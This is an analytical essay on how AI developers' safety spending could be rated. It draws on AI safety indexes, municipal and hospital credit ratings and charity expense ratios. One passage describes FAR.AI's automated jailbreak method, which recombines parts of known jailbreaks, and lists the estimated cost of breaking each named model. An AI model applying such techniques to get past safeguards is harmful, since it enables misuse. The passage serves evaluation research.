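Safety ratings cover much that credit ratings leave out, such as how a developer tests its models and what it has promised to do if they become dangerous. But safety ratings depend heavily on what developers choose to publish, and developers publish very little about money. None of four prominent ratings from 2025 and 2026 grades a developer on the size of its safety budget.

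The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest of the four. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, especially AI. It published the fourth edition in July 2026.

### How the AI Safety Index works

The institute graded nine companies. It chose them mainly for the capability of their models on a public leaderboard, and made sure that North America, Europe and Asia each had at least one. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

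- Risk assessment (6 indicators): how thoroughly a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders check the results.
- Current harms (9): scores on standard safety tests, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4): the quality of a company's published policy for managing severe risks.
- Existential safety (4): plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.
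- Governance and accountability (4): the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and positions on AI laws.

Most of the evidence came from public documents, news reports and other organisations' tests, up to 3 June 2026. The institute also sent each company a survey, and five of the nine answered. For the first time, xAI did not respond.

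Seven outside experts, most of them academics, each graded only the domains that matched their expertise. The institute described what each letter grade should mean. For example, a C for safety frameworks means a basic policy without clear thresholds or details of who decides. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute converted their grades into points, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them across reviewers in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

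| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in previous edition | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | No |
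| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F | No |

A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI scored 2.28 and got a C because a C+ requires 2.3 and the institute appears to round down, though its own commentary calls the grade a C+ in one place. If all seven reviewers had graded every domain, raising three of OpenAI's 42 grades by 0.3 points each would have earned it a C+. A few close decisions are much less likely to explain the gap of nearly a full point between OpenAI and Meta.

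Existential safety was the weakest domain. The institute found that no company had published either an explicit strategy for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities or a numerical limit on the risk of losing control. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better than the rest only because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. The two indicators for these are the ones in the index that come closest to measuring funding.

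### How far the index captures funding

The first of them, "Technical AI Safety Research", counts published work that could help prevent extreme harm from AI, including research on how models work internally and how to test them for dangerous abilities. From 2023 to May 2026 the institute counted 46 publications from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba Cloud and none from the other four companies.

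The institute treats such research as a sign of investment, but the number of papers is a poor guide to cost. One paper might take two people a month and hardly any compute, while another might take a large team a year. The count also leaves out work that a company keeps private. Google DeepMind's total fell from 13 in 2023 to 9 in 2025, which could mean a smaller budget, bigger projects or more caution about publishing.

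The other indicator, "Supporting External Safety Research", covers mentoring, grants and model access for researchers outside the company. Here the reviewers did see some dollar figures. The institute's evidence lists a Google DeepMind fund that gives $5 million to $15 million a year, and $7.5 million that OpenAI committed to a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer researchers model credits, typically worth up to about $1,000. These sums are small by the industry's standards, as even $15 million would have covered only about seven hours of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026. They also don't measure internal budgets, since a company could give money to outsiders while underfunding its own safety teams.

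The most direct question about resources is in the survey, where the institute asks each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff. It also asks them to separate immediate product safety from longer-term research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave a headcount. Google DeepMind left the question blank.

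No survey question covers safety budgets or the share of compute that goes to safety work. Even complete headcounts would have left out compute, which is usually a developer's largest cost. Only one answer option mentions a budget. It appears in a question about whistleblowing and says that investigators can pay for outside AI experts without management's approval. None of the three companies that answered the question selected that option.

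The omission is partly practical, because the institute chose indicators for which it could find useful evidence. It acknowledges that this leaves out important things, such as spending on security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model), which companies rarely disclose.

If the reviewers had weighted every indicator in a domain equally, the two research indicators would have made up half of the existential safety grade and about 8% of the overall score. So a developer could double its safety budget and see almost no change in its overall grade, especially if it spent the money on unpublished work.

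The index does include evidence of commitment in a broader sense, such as an indicator for whether a company's legal structure allows it to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose as well as a duty to shareholders. xAI gave up a similar status in 2024.

The institute also tracks how companies' promises change. Google DeepMind's first safety framework said that the company would pause development in some circumstances. The second version said only that the company's response might involve a pause, and the third dropped the commitment. The reviewers say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have also weakened promises to pause. A rater could track funding pledges in the same way, by comparing each version with the last.

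No indicator covers a developer's financial capacity, such as its cash, debts or profits. xAI received an F even though its owner, SpaceX, has investment-grade credit ratings.

### Other ways to rate safety

Three other ratings use narrower evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the written safety policies of 12 companies for SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their models. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, attacked four models to see how easily their safeguards would break (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026).

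| Rating | What the raters observe | Who scores it | Does money enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Public documents, survey answers, test results and reported incidents | Seven outside reviewers | Mainly as grants and credits for outside researchers |
| SaferAI's ratings | Published safety policies | SaferAI's researchers | Not as a topic of its own |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What companies disclose | University researchers | Through disclosure about compute, whatever the amount |
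| AI Security Leaderboard | Models' responses to attacks | FAR.AI, using automated attacks | As the attacker's cost |

SaferAI's method is the easiest to check because Stelling and colleagues published a score, their reasoning and any supporting quotations for every company on every criterion. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

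The scores cover only what companies have written down, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. They group their criteria under 13 headings, such as risk modelling, audit and board oversight. None of these is about funding, so funding can be at most a minor part of the score. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. Anthropic's first place in both ratings is therefore weaker confirmation than first place in two fully independent ratings would be.

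The transparency index comes closest to measuring how much compute goes to safety. Nine of its 100 indicators concern compute, including how a company allocates it. But companies earn points for disclosure, so one that disclosed giving 1% of its compute to safety could score as well as one that disclosed giving 20%. Compute was also among the topics on which companies disclosed least.

The average score on the transparency index was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures aren't fully comparable because the researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

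FAR.AI's leaderboard depends least on what companies say. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) into their basic parts, built software to recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models. They call a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cyberattacks. For each model, they estimated what an attacker using the same software would spend to find a universal jailbreak.

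Developing an attack on xAI's Grok 4.5 that worked in every field the researchers tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These prices are for an attacker who makes little effort, and a skilled one could probably find many more attacks that work.

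The dollar figures are useful for comparing safeguards, but they don't measure what a developer spent. A cheap filter that blocks a common attack might raise the price of an attack more than an expensive research programme does. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, but doesn't give an amount. Safety work also includes more than safeguards against misuse.

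Even so, the tests exposed a weakness in Gemini's safeguards that the AI Safety Index largely missed. Google DeepMind had told the Future of Life Institute that it had fully implemented its safety framework, and it finished third in the index. A few weeks later, FAR.AI reported how little it took to break Gemini's safeguards. Both statements can be true, because the company was referring to the measures required for the risks it had detected. But the index gave readers little reason to expect that Gemini's safeguards were closer in strength to Grok's than to Claude's.

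### How well the AI Safety Index stands up to criticism

The Future of Life Institute takes a position in the debate it is judging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and a company's stance on regulation is one of the indicators. Two other indicators give companies credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

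The institute leaves the grading to volunteer reviewers, whom it says it chose for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The survey and letter indicators seem to have had little influence on the grades. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the letter, yet it got a D for information sharing, the same as xAI and Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The choice of reviewers probably matters more, since a panel that thought the danger from superintelligence was remote would presumably have given higher grades for existential safety.

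Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that its customers can add the safety controls that suit their own use. This objection is partly right, because one indicator rewards companies for preventing customers from removing a model's safeguards, which is hard to do when people run the model on their own computers. But openness can't explain most of Mistral's low score. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also release open models, and both got a C- for current harms, where Mistral got an F. Mistral also hadn't published a safety framework, which a company can do even if its models are open.

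The grades are hard to reproduce because reviewers set their own weights. Two reviewers could agree on all the facts and still grade a company differently because one cares more about outside audits. The institute acknowledges this tension between expert judgment and consistency. The domains themselves are weighted equally, though, and changing those weights would barely affect the order at the top of the table. Anthropic's letter grade matched or beat OpenAI's in all six domains, OpenAI's matched or beat Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind beat Meta in every one. The order further down is less secure. Only 0.01 points separate Z.ai from Alibaba Cloud, and xAI beat Z.ai in two domains despite finishing two places below it.

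The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which makes it harder to judge how much the reviewers' discretion matters. Outsiders can't tell whether a C came from reviewers who all agreed or from a mixture of As and Fs. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank, especially academics whose students hope to work at the companies, but the institute could protect them and still publish the range of grades in each domain.

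The most serious weakness is that a company may score well for disclosing more rather than for behaving better. The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores, averaging 1.83 points compared with 0.58 for the other four. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer, so the gap doesn't prove that answering raised their grades. But the effect of disclosure is automatic in the assessment of whistleblowing policies, where the institute gave zero for any item on which it had no information.

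The Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also can't verify what individual companies tell it, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. Its criticism of xAI shows why this matters for funding. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, but xAI hadn't answered the survey, so it may have had a team that it didn't describe.

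Some of the evidence is outside the companies' control, which limits the problem. Meta answered the survey and still got a D- for current harms, after reviewers cited its record on children's safety. Disclosure can also count against a company. OpenAI reported that many of its staff were using its model before outside tests of it had finished, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier.

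Testing models directly avoids much of this reliance on disclosure, but the testers may have ties to the companies. In its survey answers, OpenAI names FAR.AI among the groups that tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, before its release. OpenAI says it gives outside assessors free credits as needed, which it doesn't regard as a financial incentive. FAR.AI wasn't among the three assessors that OpenAI listed as having no financial ties to it. That doesn't establish that OpenAI paid FAR.AI, or that FAR.AI favoured GPT-5.6 Sol on its leaderboard, where it ran the same attacks on every model.

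## How are governments, universities and hospitals rated, and what would carry over?

Credit agencies have long rated cities, universities and nonprofit hospitals, which exist to serve a public purpose rather than make a profit. That purpose needs money every year, and in a bad year spending on it competes with debt payments for the same cash. A rater of safety funding would face a similar situation and could use several of the agencies' ratios with small changes. But the agencies designed these ratios to protect lenders, so a city can cut library services and keep its rating.

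### What the agencies score

S&P Global Ratings' *Methodology For Rating U.S. Governments* (2024) applies to about 10,700 states, counties, cities, school districts and other local bodies. An analyst scores each one from 1 (best) to 6 on five equally weighted factors, then averages the scores. This average is combined with a separate score for the legal system the government works under, which covers matters such as whether it can raise taxes without a public vote. The result is a provisional grade, which analysts can raise or lower for anything the scores don't cover.

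Moody's considers similar factors but weights them differently. Its weights in the table come from *US Cities and Counties* (2024), *Higher Education Methodology* (2021) and *US Not-for-profit Healthcare* (2024).

| Borrower | Agency | Factors and weights |
|---|---|---|
| City or county | S&P | Economy 20%, financial performance 20%, reserves and liquidity 20%, management 20%, debt and liabilities 20% |
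| City or county | Moody's | Economy 30%, financial performance 30%, debt and other long-term obligations 30%, legal control over revenue and spending 10% |
| University | Moody's | Market profile 20%, scale 15%, four other factors 65% |
| Nonprofit hospital | Moody's (February 2024 version) | Market position 45%, operating performance and liquidity 35%, debt 20% |

A university's market profile, one of five rating factors, covers its brand and the support it can expect from governments. The other four are its operating performance, financial resources, debt and financial policy.

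Moody's published another version of its hospital method in October 2024. Moody's Ratings' *US Public Finance* (2026) reports that the latest version had been in use for about three months by September 2026, with over 50 reviews completed.

S&P rates hospitals using a grid described in *U.S. And Canadian Not-For-Profit Acute Care Health Care Organizations* (2018). It scores the hospital's business, including its local economy, market position and management, on one side of the grid and its finances on the other. A hospital that is "strong" on both starts at A, but one with a strong business and "vulnerable" finances starts at BBB- or BB+, just above or just below the investment-grade line.

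### The main ratios

Days of cash on hand is the number of days a hospital could pay its running costs from unrestricted cash and investments if no more money came in. Hospitals averaged 194 days in fiscal 2024, according to Moody's figures reported in *Hospital cash flow on the rise* (Becker's Hospital Review).

A hypothetical hospital spends $730 million a year, excluding depreciation, which uses no cash. That is $2 million a day, so $160 million of unrestricted cash and investments would last 80 days. If $20 million of the cash came from a bank credit line, an analyst may subtract it because the hospital will have to repay it, leaving $140 million, or 70 days.

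The adjustment could lower this hospital's rating. Under S&P's criteria, a stand-alone hospital with less than 75 days of cash generally can't be rated above the BBB category, and one with less than 50 days can't be rated above BB. S&P makes exceptions, for instance when a hospital's reserves exceed its long-term debt. More than 365 days of cash can raise the rating by a notch. Analysts made this kind of adjustment in the *Ratings Report for Eastern Maine Healthcare Systems* (2026), removing 18 days of cash that the system had drawn from its credit line or received in advance from insurers and other payers.

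S&P compares a city's reserves with its annual revenue. Reserves above 15% of revenue get the best initial score, and reserves below 1% get the worst. Moody's compares a university's total cash and investments with its annual operating expenses, so a university with enough to pay two years of expenses has a ratio of 2.

Debt-service coverage compares the cash a borrower earns in a year, before debt payments, with the interest and principal it owes. A ratio below 1 means the borrower must use savings or borrow more to pay its lenders. The ratio can fall quickly. At Montefiore Medical Center in New York, it dropped from 3.4 to 1.29 in 2025, measured against the year with the largest debt payments, while cash on hand fell from 80 days to 58. KBRA's *Albert Einstein College of Medicine, NY (Guaranteed by Montefiore Medical Center, NY)* cites this decline as the reason for revising the rating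 outlook.

The timing of debt payments can also inflate the ratio. The Maine system fell below the minimum coverage its lenders required in 2024. It then began paying some of its debt costs in advance, which reduced the payments counted in the following year, and its ratio for fiscal 2025 was 8.97. Its analysts welcomed the early payments because falling short again could have put the system in default, but a reader who saw only the ratio would think the system was far stronger than it was.

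### How much management counts

Management counts for a fifth of a government's average score at S&P. Analysts look at budgeting (35% of the management score), long-term planning (35%) and written financial policies (30%). Governments score best when they compare their budgets with results during the year and have multiyear plans with clear funding. Analysts then adjust for problems such as fraud, political gridlock or persistent audit findings.

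Poor management can lower a rating by more than its weight suggests. The worst management score generally keeps a government out of the A category, however rich its residents are. S&P usually lowers a hospital's rating by one notch for "vulnerable" management and by several for "highly vulnerable" management. It also limits a hospital to the B category if its managers seem unwilling to support its debts. S&P Global Ratings' *ESG In Credit Ratings Deep Dive* (2024) reports that governance accounted for a rising share of the rating actions linked to environmental, social or governance factors in US public finance.

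Similar caps in a rating of safety funding would stop a developer with huge cash reserves from scoring well after abandoning its safety promises.

### Why analysts can rate these bodies at all

Audited accounts that follow common rules let analysts compare a city in Ohio with one in Texas. Cities also debate and adopt their budgets in public. For a hospital, S&P normally uses three years of accounts, typically weighted 45%, 35% and 20% from the most recent year to the oldest.

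Cities continue to disclose financial information after they sell bonds. US law largely prevents the Securities and Exchange Commission from making cities file documents before a bond sale, so the commission's Rule 15c2-12 applies to the banks that sell the bonds. Before a bank underwrites most municipal bond issues of $1 million or more, it must make sure the borrower has promised in writing to publish financial information every year. The borrower also promises to report certain events within ten business days, including missed payments, rating changes and draws on reserves that reflect financial trouble. Anyone can read these filings for free on the EMMA website.

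Similarly, banks, large investors or major customers could refuse to deal with an AI developer until it promised in writing to publish its safety budget every year. Such a promise could also bind a company that isn't listed on a stock exchange.

Late or incomplete accounts can lower a rating. S&P can reduce a city's management score if important information is missing or arrives late. Moody's takes off up to two notches for missing disclosures, including one notch if a city reports only its cash and leaves out unpaid bills.

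The agencies treat missing data differently. If S&P can't get data on a government's pension liability, it typically assumes the worst score for that item. If a city doesn't report what it owes for retired workers' healthcare, Moody's typically enters zero and takes off half a notch. A city with a very large liability might therefore do better with Moody's by not reporting it. A rater of safety funding would need to penalize a missing figure more than a low one, or developers with small safety budgets would have a reason to hide them.

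### What carries over to AI developers

The measure of reserves carries over best, because an AI developer must keep paying for safety staff and computing capacity in a bad year, just as a hospital must keep paying its nurses. But the ratio is harder to interpret when a company is growing fast. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, before its listing. The table shows how long that money would have lasted at three different rates of spending.

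| Rate of spending | Per day | Days the cash would last |
|---|---|---|
| Computing costs in the first half of 2026 | About $50 million | About 2,600 |
| Payments due under contracts and leases in the 12 months after September 2026 | About $194 million | About 680 |
| Average payments due from October 2026 to the end of 2030 | About $291 million | About 450 |

All three rates leave out wages and revenue, so they don't predict when Anthropic would run out of money. They show that the company would look nearly six times safer if its days of cash were calculated from past spending instead of its average future payments. The choice matters far less for a hospital, because its costs change much less from year to year.

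Moody's has a similar fix for cities. It uses the payments a city would make if it repaid its debt evenly over 20 years instead of its actual debt payments, so the city can't improve its ratio by postponing payments. Averaging a developer's commitments over several years would serve the same purpose.

The measure of scale that Moody's uses for universities would carry over badly to AI developers. A university gets the best score once its annual revenue reaches $2.5 billion, and Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A threshold that all the large developers passed easily wouldn't help a rater tell them apart.

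AI developers have no real counterpart to the power to tax. S&P can raise a hospital's rating by up to four notches if the hospital can levy taxes. Taxing power also helps explain why cities rate so highly. *Ohio credit landscape* (Anderson, 2025) gives the median Moody's rating for US cities as Aa3, equivalent to seven notches above Anthropic's BB+ from KBRA. The closest thing an AI developer has is the ability to sell more shares. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion that way in November 2026, but investors, unlike taxpayers, can refuse to pay, and they are most likely to refuse when the developer is in trouble.

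AI developers also lack the stable demand that cities and hospitals usually have. S&P treats a city's economy as riskier if its ten largest taxpayers make up more than 25% of the tax base. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. S&P also lowers its rating by one notch for stand-alone hospitals with narrow sources of revenue, such as cancer or psychiatric hospitals. A company that sells only AI has similarly narrow sources of revenue.

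State support is weaker still, at least for American developers. Moody's accepts somewhat weaker finances from public universities than from private ones because governments help fund the public ones. That help can fall short. Moody's cut Boston Medical Center to Baa3 in 2026 and expected it to have only about 45 to 70 days of cash without meaningful state support, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *16 health system rating downgrades* (2026). A developer's closest substitute is a rich shareholder, but a rater should give this less credit than state support because the same slump could hurt both the shareholder and the developer.

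Management scores carry over well. A rater could ask whether a developer has a funded safety plan for the next few years, whether anyone compares the plan with actual spending, and whether the board sees the results. A company could answer these financial planning questions without revealing its research.

### A ring-fenced safety fund

Universities hold large endowments, and donors often restrict their gifts to a particular purpose, such as cancer research. The university can't legally use that money for something else, even in a bad year. An AI developer could protect safety work with a similar restriction.

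A **ring-fenced safety fund** would be money a developer has placed in a legally separate trust and can't take back or use as collateral. Independent trustees would release it only for safety work, as defined in the trust's founding document. A rater could measure the fund in years of cover, which is its balance divided by the developer's planned safety spending for the coming year.

A developer that plans to spend $3 billion a year on safety work could cover two years with a $6 billion fund. Moody's assumes that universities typically spend 5% of their cash and investments each year, averaged over three years. At that rate, the developer would need a $60 billion endowment to fund the same work indefinitely, so a temporary reserve seems much more realistic.

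The reserve would need a rule for refilling it. S&P gives states its best initial score for reserves only if they have a formal target above 8% of annual revenue or spending and a record of rebuilding the reserve after using it. A developer that made one large payment into a fund and never added to it would deserve less credit each year.

Bondholders already have this kind of protection. John Fitzgibbon Memorial Hospital, a 60-bed hospital in Missouri, failed to make its bond payments in February 2026. Becker's Hospital Review's *Fitch downgrades Missouri hospital to 'D' rating* reports that a trustee was holding a separate reserve for those payments and kept it for the bondholders. The hospital's patients had no such reserve. A safety fund would use the same legal arrangement, a reserve held by a trustee, to protect someone other than bondholders.

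A fund would probably make a developer look slightly weaker to its lenders. Fitch (2022) left more than $1 billion of restricted assets out of its liquidity ratios when it rated Rush, a hospital system in Chicago. Money in a safety trust would presumably be left out too, since lenders couldn't reach it. The fund would also be good evidence of commitment, because a developer that only wanted to look responsible could publish a promise instead, without looking weaker to lenders.

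The fund has some weaknesses:

- The developer would need to pay into it while healthy, because US bankruptcy courts can reverse some transfers that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed.
- Cash might not buy computing capacity when it is scarce, so a fund should probably hold some of its value as prepaid compute.
- The developer could cut its ordinary safety budget by a dollar for every dollar the fund paid out. A rater would have to look at total safety spending as well as the fund.

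### A safety coverage ratio

Debt-service coverage can be adapted by replacing the debt payments with planned safety spending:

**Safety coverage ratio = free cash before safety spending ÷ planned safety spending**

Here, free cash before safety spending means the cash a developer's business brings in over a year, minus debt payments, payments under contracts it can't cancel, and running costs other than safety work. An analyst should count each payment only once. New loans and share sales don't count as cash coming in. Optional investment, such as building an extra data centre, isn't subtracted, because the ratio measures what the developer could spend on safety if it chose to. Ordinary free cash flow would be the wrong starting point because it already excludes money spent on safety work and optional investment.

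The invented developer in the earlier example had $20 billion left after running costs, with $12 billion due under purchase commitments, $6 billion due to lenders and $3 billion of safety work planned. After meeting its purchase commitments, it would have $8 billion for $6 billion of debt payments, a debt-service coverage ratio of 1.33. After making those payments, it would have $2 billion for $3 billion of safety work, a safety coverage ratio of 0.67.

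The ratio's main weakness is that the developer sets the denominator, its planned safety spending. A developer could double its safety coverage ratio by planning half as much safety work, whereas a hospital can't halve its debt payments by changing its plans. One remedy is to use the higher of the coming year's planned spending and the previous year's actual spending. A sudden cut would then not improve the ratio immediately, but a developer could still cut its budget gradually, and one that had never spent much would still look well covered. Because the ratio measures a developer's capacity to fund its safety budget, it should appear next to the size of that budget.

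Many AI developers would have a ratio below 1, or below zero, because they still spend more than they earn. The ratio is more informative alongside the size of a developer's fund. In the example, a $6 billion fund could cover the $1 billion shortfall for six years if nothing else changed. If free cash fell to zero, the fund would last only two years.

### Whom these ratings protect

S&P gives its best score for the balance between revenue and spending to places where governments have ample room to cut spending, and Moody's has a similar test. S&P can also mark a city down if its politicians lack the will to raise revenue or cut services. A mayor who refuses to close a clinic during a budget crisis may therefore hurt the city's rating.

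In November 2023, for example, New York City's mayor ordered spending cuts across city agencies, and most of the public library branches with Sunday hours ended them. The city's main bonds kept their ratings of Aa2 from Moody's and AA from S&P. The library cuts were tiny in a budget of more than $100 billion, and the city restored the money the following summer, so lenders had little reason to worry. But people who relied on the ratings would not have learned about the library cuts. A developer could likewise close a safety team that makes up a small part of its costs without affecting its credit rating.

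The agencies do give some weight to services. Moody's warns that when debts and pensions crowd out a city's basic services, the risk of default rises. It also takes off half a notch when a city's buildings and equipment have lost 65% or more of their original value to depreciation, because the city will probably have to borrow to replace them. Neglected safety work might also lead to large bills later, but nobody can yet estimate the cost of safety research a developer decided not to fund the way an engineer can inspect an old bridge and estimate the cost of replacing it.

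Lenders also have no reason to ask how much of a borrower's money goes to its public purpose, which charity raters try to measure.

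## How are charities rated on mission spending, and what would carry over?

Charity Navigator, an American nonprofit, rates other charities from zero to four stars to help donors choose between them. One of its measures is the program expense ratio, the share of a charity's spending that goes to its mission rather than to administration and fundraising. An AI developer's safety share, the fraction of its spending that goes to safety work, would be the same kind of ratio. Researchers have studied the program expense ratio for decades, so its faults are well known.

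### How Charity Navigator scores a charity

Charity Navigator rates charities on 49 metrics, grouped into four "beacons": accountability and finance, impact and measurement, leadership and planning, and culture and compensation. It scores each beacon out of 100, and the weighted total determines the star rating. A charity with a total of 90 or more gets four stars.

Charity Navigator's *Accountability & Finance* describes the beacon that deals with money. Part of it covers audits, loans to insiders and any theft of the charity's assets. The rest covers financial health, including the program expense ratio, averaged over three years, and the charity's debts relative to its assets. For donor-funded charities with more than $2 million in revenue, it also covers the cost of raising each dollar and how long the charity could keep running without new income. That last measure resembles a hospital's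 days of cash on hand. Because all of these count toward one score, large reserves can partly offset a low share of spending on the mission.

Charity evaluators have no common pass mark for the program expense ratio. Charity Navigator converts the ratio into points on a scale, and its financial thresholds vary by cause and size, according to Armanino's 2023 slides, *Boost Your Charity Navigator Rating*. The BBB Wise Giving Alliance, another American evaluator, requires every charity to put at least 65% of its spending into programs.

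The figures come from Form 990, a public return that most US charities must file with the Internal Revenue Service every year. The charity splits each type of expense, such as salaries or rent, among three columns: program services, management and fundraising. Charity Navigator divides the total of the program column by the total of all three. Small charities can file a shorter version, but Charity Navigator won't rate those that file only that.

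An officer signs the form under penalty of perjury, but the charity itself decides how to divide its costs, and it can file without an audit. If a director works on both a vaccination campaign and the accounts, someone has to estimate how much of her time went to each.

### What happens when a charity moves its costs

A charity that spends $100 million a year, $80 million of it on programs, has a program expense ratio of 80%. If it decides that $5 million of rent, computing and managers' time supports its programs, and counts that amount as program spending, the ratio rises to 85% even though the charity does no additional program work. A charity at 62% could pass the 65% standard in the same way.

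The new figure may even be more accurate, since programs do need offices and managers. This makes abuse hard to prove. Charity Navigator's *Tips to Improve Your Finance and Accountability Score* (2022) told charities to "be mindful of expense allocations", which is sensible advice for a careless charity but also helps one that wants a better score.

Misreporting seems to be common. In the early 2000s the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, run by researchers at the Urban Institute and Indiana University, examined more than 220,000 Form 990s and surveyed about 1,500 charities. Nearly 13% of charities reported spending nothing on management, and 37% of those that received at least $50,000 in private donations reported no fundraising costs. Some of these zeros could be accurate, for instance where volunteers raise the money, but it is hard to believe that more than a third of charities with that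 much in donations raised them for free.

*Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2008) used a better test. It compared charities' Form 990s with a second source, the reports that some states require on their telemarketing campaigns, which include how much the telemarketers kept. Charities often failed to report the telemarketers' fees properly on the Form 990. Nobody has a similar second source for AI developers' safety spending.

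### Pressure to look lean

Even an honestly reported ratio can do harm. Gregory and Howard (2009) described a "nonprofit starvation cycle", in which donors expect low overheads, charities cut or hide their overheads in response, and donors who see the lower reported figures then expect even less. The Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project had studied nine charities closely and found broken computers and staff who lacked the training their jobs required.

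Lecy and Searing (2015) looked for the nonprofit starvation cycle in 25 years of American data. Reported overheads fell, mainly because charities reported spending less on the pay of ordinary staff and on professional fees. The data can't fully separate real cuts from costs that charities had moved to another category, so the study is better evidence of the pressure to report low overheads than of how much harm that pressure did.

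An experiment by Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014) shows that the pressure on charities to keep overheads low comes from donors. The researchers sent letters on behalf of an education charity to 40,000 potential donors, in four groups of 10,000. A standard appeal raised $8,040. They told the other three groups about a $10,000 gift from another donor, but described a different use for it each time. The appeal raised $13,220 when the gift had simply gone to the project, $12,210 when it would match new donations, and $23,120 when it had covered the overheads, so that every new dollar would go to the project.

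Charity Navigator has since stopped scoring administrative and fundraising expense ratios, which it called outdated. The change matters less than it appears to because program, administrative and fundraising costs add up to 100% of spending. A charity that spends a larger share on administration therefore still gets a lower program expense ratio, unless it spends a smaller share on fundraising.

### GiveWell's alternative

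GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends a small number of charities, mostly in global health, judges them by how much good an additional dollar would do and gives little weight to overhead. For a charity that hands out mosquito nets, GiveWell's researchers estimate the cost of a net, how many people will sleep under it and how many deaths that will prevent, then calculate a cost per life saved. A charity with an expensive head office can do well on this measure if its nets reach enough children.

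GiveWell also asks whether a charity could put more money to use, which it calls room for more funding. In November 2013 it stopped recommending the Against Malaria Foundation, previously its top choice, because the charity still had much of the money it had received and was struggling to finalise new distributions of nets. GiveWell still thought well of the work, and it restored the recommendation a year later. A program expense ratio would not have revealed the problem, since unspent money isn't an expense.

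This approach takes far more work per charity, and it depends on evidence about results. Randomised trials have measured how many deaths bed nets prevent, but safety research has no agreed unit of success. Much of its value also lies in preventing disasters that may never happen, so an estimate of harm prevented per dollar would be mostly guesswork.

The question about room for more funding carries over more easily. A safety team that is short of compute can't do much with a larger salary budget, and one that can't find qualified researchers may not be able to use more money or compute. A rater could ask a developer which safety projects it turned down last year, and whether the reason was money, compute or people. A developer that turned down many good projects for lack of compute is probably underfunding safety, whatever its safety share.

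### What a safety share would inherit

Charities and AI developers both have shared costs. After a developer trains a model, it usually trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, which makes the model both safer and a better product. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year, including $300 million on dedicated safety teams and $1 billion on this further training.

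| How much of the $1 billion counts as safety work | Total safety spending | Safety share of all spending |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | 3% |
| Half | $800 million | 8% |
| All | $1.3 billion | 13% |

All three answers are defensible, and the highest is more than four times the lowest. In the charity example, moving costs between categories changed the ratio by five percentage points on a base of 80. The effect is much larger here because shared costs are large compared with the dedicated safety budget. Someone would have to choose a definition before auditors could check that a developer applied it consistently.

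When a charity sends out a letter that both teaches people about heart disease and asks for money, accounting rules let it count part of the cost as program spending only if the letter passes tests of its purpose, audience and content. Otherwise the whole cost generally counts as fundraising. A rater of AI developers could likewise exclude costs shared between safety and product work from safety spending unless the developer showed that it had spent more than the product alone required. This would understate some developers' efforts but give them a reason to keep better records.

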